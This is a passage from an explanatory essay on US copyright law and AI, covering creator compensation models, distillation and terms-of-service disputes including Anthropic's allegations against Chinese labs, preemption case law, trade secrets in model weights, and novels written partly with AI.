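These results depend on the company's buying power. AI companies that competed with each other would have to offer creators more, and creators with a good income from readers would depend less on those payments. The long-run decline also requires a company that considers only immediate profit and cannot pay more for originality. If it could pay more, the original creators would have less reason to leave.

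As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for creators collectively, much as ASCAP does for songwriters. It would combine payment for effort with fixed sums, and give more to those who contribute more. In the model, this restores the ideal amount of effort, but only because the intermediary knows how original everyone's work is. A real intermediary would have to find out how original each work is, and would probably need an antitrust exemption.

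Dai and colleagues do not model output protection, so they can't say whether output protection changes the best training rule. But their work suggests that a ruling against fair use could leave creators with a smaller payment than Yang and Zhang's regulator would choose.

### How paying creators can reduce their sales

In March 2026, the European Parliament called for creators to be paid when AI is trained on their work and to be able to opt out. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a policy might do on a platform that sells both human-made and AI-made content, as Shutterstock and Adobe Stock do.

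In the paper's model, one creator makes better pictures than the other. Customers buy from either creator or have the platform's AI generate a picture that fits their taste exactly. The platform sets both prices. If a creator leaves, the platform also loses her training data.

Without payment for training, the platform has to keep its prices for human pictures low enough for the weaker creator to make some sales, or she will leave. With payment, her share of the AI revenue is enough to keep her there. The platform can then raise the price of human pictures and push customers towards its AI. The formulas give these results for one of the paper's examples, in which creators receive 30% of revenue:

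| | No payment for training | Payment for training |
|---|---|---|
| **Price of a human picture** | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| **Price of an AI picture** | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| **Customers who buy from the better creator** | 35% | 7.5% |
| **Customers who buy from the weaker creator** | 5% | 0% |
| **Customers who use the AI** | 60% | 92.5% |

The AI is equally good in both columns, so the change comes entirely from the platform's pricing. Payment is counterproductive if it is meant to keep people buying human work, but it does support creators. The better creator's income more than doubles and the weaker creator's rises about fifteenfold, before subtracting the cost of taking part. Total welfare also rises, although customers are worse off.

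The result requires one company to control the price of both kinds of work. A chatbot developer doesn't set the price of novels, so it can't use this method to push readers away from them. The platform must also lose something when a creator leaves. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that if the platform had permanent rights to a creator's old pictures, it would have less reason to protect her sales, even if it didn't pay her. The effect also disappears if the AI is hard enough to direct. A payment based on each creator's contribution may be too small to keep someone whose pictures barely improve the AI.

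This model also leaves out output protection, but its effect is fairly easy to add. If customers value an AI picture less because they can't own it, the effect is the same as that of extra prompting effort, which the paper covers. In the example above, the loss of ownership would have to remove about two thirds of the picture's value before the weaker creator started selling again. Probably only customers who need exclusive rights would discount it that much.

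### Proposals to link the rules by law

A statute could link the two rules by letting developers train for free on the condition that nobody owns the outputs. *Copyleft for Alleviating AIGC Copyright Dilemma* (2024) proposes a similar arrangement for outputs. Copyleft licences let anyone reuse a work, provided they share their own versions on the same terms. The paper applies the idea to three disputes, including the *New York Times* suit against OpenAI, and concludes that it could ease them.

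Copyleft cannot work for purely machine-made pictures in the United States. Under *Thaler*, nobody holds copyright in them, so nobody can use copyright to set conditions on copying them. A statute would have to create the duty to share.

For the same reason, the wider bargain would take little from developers, who would be giving up rights they don't have. To make the exchange meaningful, Congress would have to remove protection from works that people make with AI's help. Those rights usually matter more to the users than to the developer, who sells access to the model. Users would therefore lose rights so that developers could train for free, and the people who created the training works would still receive nothing.

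The reverse bargain would protect more outputs in return for payment for training data. Yang supports a version of it in London Business School's *To copyright or not to copyright*, arguing that a country that wants to give AI content more copyright "must also strengthen mechanisms that compensate humans" for their original work. He recommends balancing the two policies, but does not suggest that a user's copyright should depend on whether the developer paid.

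Making copyright in AI outputs depend on payment would be awkward, because a novelist who used an AI system would have to find out whether its developer had paid for its training data to know what she owned. In a 2023 interview quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Larry Lessig* (2023), the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig said AI-made works should get copyright only if the AI system registers them and records who made them and when. Lessig's condition is registration rather than payment, but a similar public register could help by listing which developers had paid. If the Constitution requires a human author, though, Congress could not offer copyright in purely machine-made outputs in exchange for payment.

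*The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) rejects the related argument that outputs need copyright so that the people whose work is used for training get paid. It calls output rights the wrong tool and prefers licences set by statute or a levy on the industry. The objection is sound, because the user or the developer would own the copyright in an output, and owning it would not require either of them to pay those people. Yang and Zhang's model gives the rejected argument some support, but only where a training fee already exists. Stronger output protection then makes users willing to pay for a better model, so the developer buys more human work.

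Other scholars propose paying creators directly. Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) propose a "learnright" in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*. Eastwood, in *How ‘learnrights’ would compensate creators for AI model training*, describes it as a right to license works for training and claim a share of AI revenue. Senftleben (2025), in *Win-Win*, worries that requiring payment before training could hold back AI, and looks for other ways to pay authors.

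US law has statutory licences for some uses, such as recording songs and retransmitting television broadcasts by cable. Dai and colleagues point out that setting the licence fee is easiest when a work also sells elsewhere. A regulator could set the fee for training AI on today's novels partly by looking at what readers pay for them. If AI training became the main market for new writing, the regulator would have no outside price as a guide.

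## When the training data was itself made by AI

If a chatbot's answers have no human author, a rival that copies them for training infringes no copyright in them, and a court has no reason to consider fair use. In this case, denying copyright to AI outputs does settle a question about training data. But the rule covers less data than it seems to, because people often contribute to material they call AI-generated.

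### What people can still own in AI-made data

A log of chatbot conversations contains the users' prompts as well as the machine's replies. A short question has no copyright, but a user who pastes in her own short story still owns the copyright in it. A person who rewrites a reply heavily enough owns the copyright in the changes. A developer that buys such a log therefore can't treat all of it as uncopyrighted.

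Someone may also own a copyright in the collection. Suppose an editor reads 100,000 AI-written stories, picks 5,000 that she finds funny and arranges them as a course in comic writing. Nobody owns the stories, but her selection and arrangement may be creative enough to be copyrighted. A developer that copies the whole course copies her selection and arrangement, but one that takes only a few hundred of the stories probably doesn't.

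Few developers build training sets through creative selection. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, point out that most collect and filter their data with software, and that taking everything available on the internet is not creative. The US also has no separate right in databases. Henderson and Lemley think any copyright in a typical dataset would cover only deliberate, individual filtering decisions. A model would also rarely resemble its dataset closely enough to infringe, so the dataset's owner would usually have to sue over the copies made to train it.

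AI-made data can also contain other people's work. If Claude answers a question with a memorised song verse, a rival that trains on the answer copies the verse too, and needs a licence from the music publisher or a fair use defence. The rival can infringe even if it doesn't know the verse is there.

### Distillation and the terms that forbid it

In distillation, a developer typically sends many prompts to another company's model, records the answers and trains its own model to respond similarly. Researchers at Stanford built a small model called Alpaca this way, by training Meta's Llama further on answers from ChatGPT.

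The developer never sees the other company's code or weights. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares distillation to reverse engineering, because the developer studies how a product behaves and infers the rest. The comparison suggests another obstacle to a copyright claim against the developer. Even if someone owned the copyright in the answers, and the developer had to justify copying them, the ability to produce similar answers would be closer to a method, which section 102 does not protect.

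AI companies therefore rely on their terms of service. In the terms Henderson and Lemley collected, OpenAI barred users from using outputs "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Midjourney had similar bans. Meta's licence for Llama 2 also had one, but Meta dropped it for Llama 3.1 and instead required developers who trained a new model on Llama's outputs to begin that model's name with "Llama".

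Several of these companies also give users whatever rights exist in the outputs. OpenAI's terms assign users all of OpenAI's interest, "if any", in them. A customer can therefore own an output, as far as anyone can, and still break the contract by training a competing model on it.

### Anthropic's accusations against Chinese developers

In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said this violated its terms of service and regional access restrictions. According to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026), Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts to run nearly 29 million exchanges since April.

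By September, Anthropic was accusing seven China-based labs of distilling Claude. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of another outlet's report, mentions one Alibaba operation with 151 million exchanges. It also describes stolen credit cards, and transcripts that labs bought from resellers.

These are one company's allegations about its competitors. Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the newspaper that distillation is a widely used way to compress models and that the allegations were meant to hold back China's technology. Distillation is common, as he says, but that does not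 answer the complaint about fake accounts.

According to ZURB's *The AI Legal Bill Is Coming Due*, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others defended distillation as a normal technique in an open letter and objected only to unlawful extraction from closed models. The letter came after the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3.

Their distinction depends on which kinds of extraction are unlawful, and courts have had little chance to decide this. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025, AI companies had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms.

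### Whether a contract can replace the missing copyright

A company that did sue would probably claim breach of contract under state law. The defendant could argue that federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, that claim. Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts state-law rights in works within the subject matter of copyright if those rights are equivalent to the ones in section 106, which include the right of reproduction. The parties would dispute whether a promise not to train on outputs is equivalent to that right.

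In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a comparable promise. ProCD sold a database of telephone listings on CD-ROM under a licence that forbade commercial use. Zeidenberg bought a copy and sold access to the listings online. Judge Easterbrook reasoned that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright, because a contract binds only the people who agree to it, while copyright binds everyone. His reasoning helps AI companies because he assumed that ProCD had no copyright in the listings. But he declined to hold that every contract avoids preemption under section 301.

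Other courts have been less willing to enforce such terms. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, did not own the lyrics but accused Google of breaching the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. In 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, found that the contract claim was an attempt to control copying, and rejected it. Henderson and Lemley consider the facts almost identical to distillation. But Anthropic's customers have to accept its terms to open an account, while anyone could read Genius's pages. That makes it easier for Anthropic to prove that a contract exists, though a court following *Genius* would still ask whether the contract controls anything besides copying.

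Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, used a different test in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Bright Data collected public posts from the social network X with automated tools and sold them. X's terms forbade this, although its users owned the posts. Alsup asked whether enforcing the terms would undermine the Copyright Act, a test known as conflict preemption. He found that it would, because X would be controlling other people's posts, preventing fair uses of them, and restricting material that copyright leaves free, such as user names. He wrote that X was trying to set up "its own private copyright system" and dismissed its complaint.

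Henderson and Lemley argue that a ban on training rival models fails the same test, and object to companies that claim fair use for their own training while using contracts to deny it to others. *Thaler* strengthens their case because copyright also leaves outputs with no human author unprotected. Henderson and Lemley add that a condition not to compete may violate antitrust law, even if the company could lawfully refuse to deal with the customer at all.

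But the posts in *Bright Data* were already public, whereas Claude's answers don't exist until someone requests them, and Anthropic pays for the computing that produces them. A judge could agree with Alsup about public posts and still hold a paying customer to its promise. Alsup also distinguished X's standard terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies, so Anthropic would have a stronger case against a large customer that had negotiated its own agreement.

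It is also unclear how many judges will follow Alsup. In a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We’ve Been Waiting For*, the law professor Guy Rub praised the ruling but acknowledged that courts had rarely used conflict preemption in such cases and that the Ninth Circuit had often refused to find contract claims preempted under section 301. Warrington Parker of the law firm Crowell & Moring reports that in *Reddit v. Anthropic*, Alsup's own district court held that Reddit's claims over Anthropic's use of its content, including breach of contract and unjust enrichment, were not preempted. In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, however, the court held that an unjust enrichment claim was preempted (Sookman 2025).

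Anthropic lost that argument against Reddit, but it could now cite the ruling in a case against a company that trained a model on the outputs of Anthropic's models. A company will find it hard to argue that websites can't enforce their bans on training if it wants courts to enforce its own.

*Thaler* gives AI companies an argument against preemption under section 301, which applies to "works of authorship". If a machine's answer is not one, section 301 may not cover it, and states may be free to protect it. The Eleventh Circuit reasoned similarly in 2004 when it allowed a state-law claim over ideas to proceed. Henderson and Lemley think that decision contradicts the statute, and other courts have preempted state claims over material that copyright law leaves unprotected by design. Their reading is more sensible, because otherwise a state could protect a machine's text in ways it could not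 protect a novelist's. The companies' argument also does not affect conflict preemption, which does not depend on the wording of section 301.

Even an enforceable contract term binds only those who agreed to it, so a lab that buys Claude transcripts from a reseller may not be bound by Anthropic's terms. Anthropic might do better with claims about fake accounts and stolen cards, which concern access to its systems rather than copying. Alsup rejected X's access claims because X had not alleged any real harm to its servers, but he allowed X to seek permission to amend them.

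### Trade secrets and ownership of the weights

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It could cover a closed model's weights, and someone who stole them would probably be liable, but a distiller never obtains them. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* sets out a theory that avoids this problem. It treats everything the model has learned as the secret, and the company makes that knowledge available only through controlled access.

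One problem for the theory is that anyone can legally buy a product and work out how it performs. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, an article about EU law, also doubts that outputs can be secret when thousands of users can get them. Both objections are strong when a customer uses an ordinary account but weaker when a lab gets access by deception, because the federal trade secret statute counts misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret. Section 301 displaces only state law, so it does not override that statute. The best candidate for a secret may be the reasoning text that some models produce before answering, if the company hides it from users. According to ClawBeat, Alibaba's largest operation targeted Claude's reasoning.

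Copyright in a model's weights would help a company against someone who copied the file, but the weights may not have a human author. Engineers choose the data and the training method, and the training program sets each weight. Henderson and Lemley compare the engineers' role to that of a person who writes a prompt. They also think weights are functional, because weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and section 102 excludes procedures from copyright.

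Copyright protects ordinary software even in its machine-readable form. However, that form is usually a translation of code that a programmer wrote, and nobody writes a model's weights in another form first. An engineer could reply that she chose training examples to give the model a particular voice and kept adjusting the model until she was satisfied. Jason Allen makes a similar argument about his Midjourney picture, so a ruling for him would help her.

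Meta once acted as though it owned its weights, sending copyright takedown notices to people who had posted unauthorised copies of Llama. It gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the notices. CCIA's statement in *Mosaic* that no author owns a model's parameters helps defend training, but a developer that relies on it will find it harder to claim copyright in its own weights.

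A company could try to claim the weights on the ground that the model had memorised the company's own text. It would have to argue that a model is a copy of what it memorises, as novelists do when they sue AI companies.

### Authors who wrote partly with AI

The human-authorship requirement can also affect an ordinary lawsuit over AI training if the plaintiff used AI to write part of her book. The owner of a US work generally has to register it before suing, and must exclude any substantial AI-generated text from the copyright claim in the application.

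If she registers before publication or within five years after it, section 410(c) makes the registration certificate prima facie evidence that her copyright is valid and that the facts stated in the certificate are true. The court accepts both unless the defendant produces evidence against them. This presumption covers only what she claimed, so if she excluded six chapters, it does not apply to them. If she claimed the whole book, the developer can try to rebut the presumption with her drafts or chat logs.

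Under section 411(b), a false statement on the application makes the registration useless for an infringement suit only if the applicant knew the statement was false and the Copyright Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. The judge must ask the Office whether it would have refused.

The Supreme Court interpreted the first condition in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022). Unicolors, a fabric design company, had registered 31 designs in one application. The Office's rules allowed this only if the company had published them together, but Unicolors had first offered some only to particular customers. The Court held that a mistake about the law can excuse an applicant just as a mistake about the facts can. It added that judges need not believe everyone who claims ignorance. They can consider how complicated the rule was and how much the applicant knew about copyright, and can treat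 deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge.

A first-time novelist who failed to mention AI text in April 2023 could plausibly say she didn't know about the disclosure policy, which the Office had published a month earlier. That claim would be hard to believe from a large publisher with its own copyright lawyers in 2026.

The second condition is harder to predict. The Office registers books that contain AI text, so the novelist would argue that the Office would only have asked her to narrow her claim. The developer would argue that the Office would have refused the claim she made, which covered the whole text.

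If the developer won on both points, the novelist would still own what she wrote. She could register again and sue, but she probably couldn't get statutory damages for copying that began before the new registration. An author who finds the error before anyone copies her book can correct it with a supplementary registration.

### A novel with 30 per cent machine-written text

Suppose a novelist publishes a 90,000-word book in 20 chapters of equal length. She wrote 14 chapters (63,000 words), and a chatbot wrote the other six (27,000 words) from short prompts. She published the chatbot's chapters unedited. She disclosed the chatbot's role, so her registration covers her own chapters and her arrangement of the whole. A developer then copies the book without a licence.

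| What the developer or its model copies | What the novelist can enforce |
|---|---|
| The whole book, for training | Her copyright in the 14 chapters, subject to fair use |
| Only the six machine-written chapters, for training | Nothing in the chatbot's wording, but perhaps expression of her own that those chapters repeat |
| 2,000 words from one of her chapters, in an output | A strong infringement claim, subject to fair use |
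| 2,000 words from a machine-written chapter, in an output | No claim to the chatbot's wording |

Her claim over the training copies survives because the developer copied 63,000 words that she owns. The law does not require every page of a book to have a human author. Statutory damages apply per work, so she could receive one award for the novel. No rule reduces that award by 30 per cent for the machine-written chapters, but a judge or jury could take them into account when choosing an amount within the permitted range.

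The six chapters are not completely free to copy either. If the chatbot continued her story, the chapters may repeat dialogue she wrote or a character she described in detail. She would keep her rights in that expression.

The chatbot's chapters could weaken her evidence of market harm. If a model gave readers one of those chapters and some of them decided not to buy the book, the developer could argue that she lost those sales because of text in which she held no copyright.

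Her position would be harder to prove if the chatbot had written about three in ten sentences throughout the book. The developer would still have copied all of her sentences for training. But if a model repeated a single page, she would have to show which sentences on it were hers, and a registration certificate does not list them. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) advises organisations to keep their prompts and record when and how they used AI. Early drafts would also help the novelist. If she had used the developer's own chatbot, the developer might also have a record of every sentence it wrote for her.
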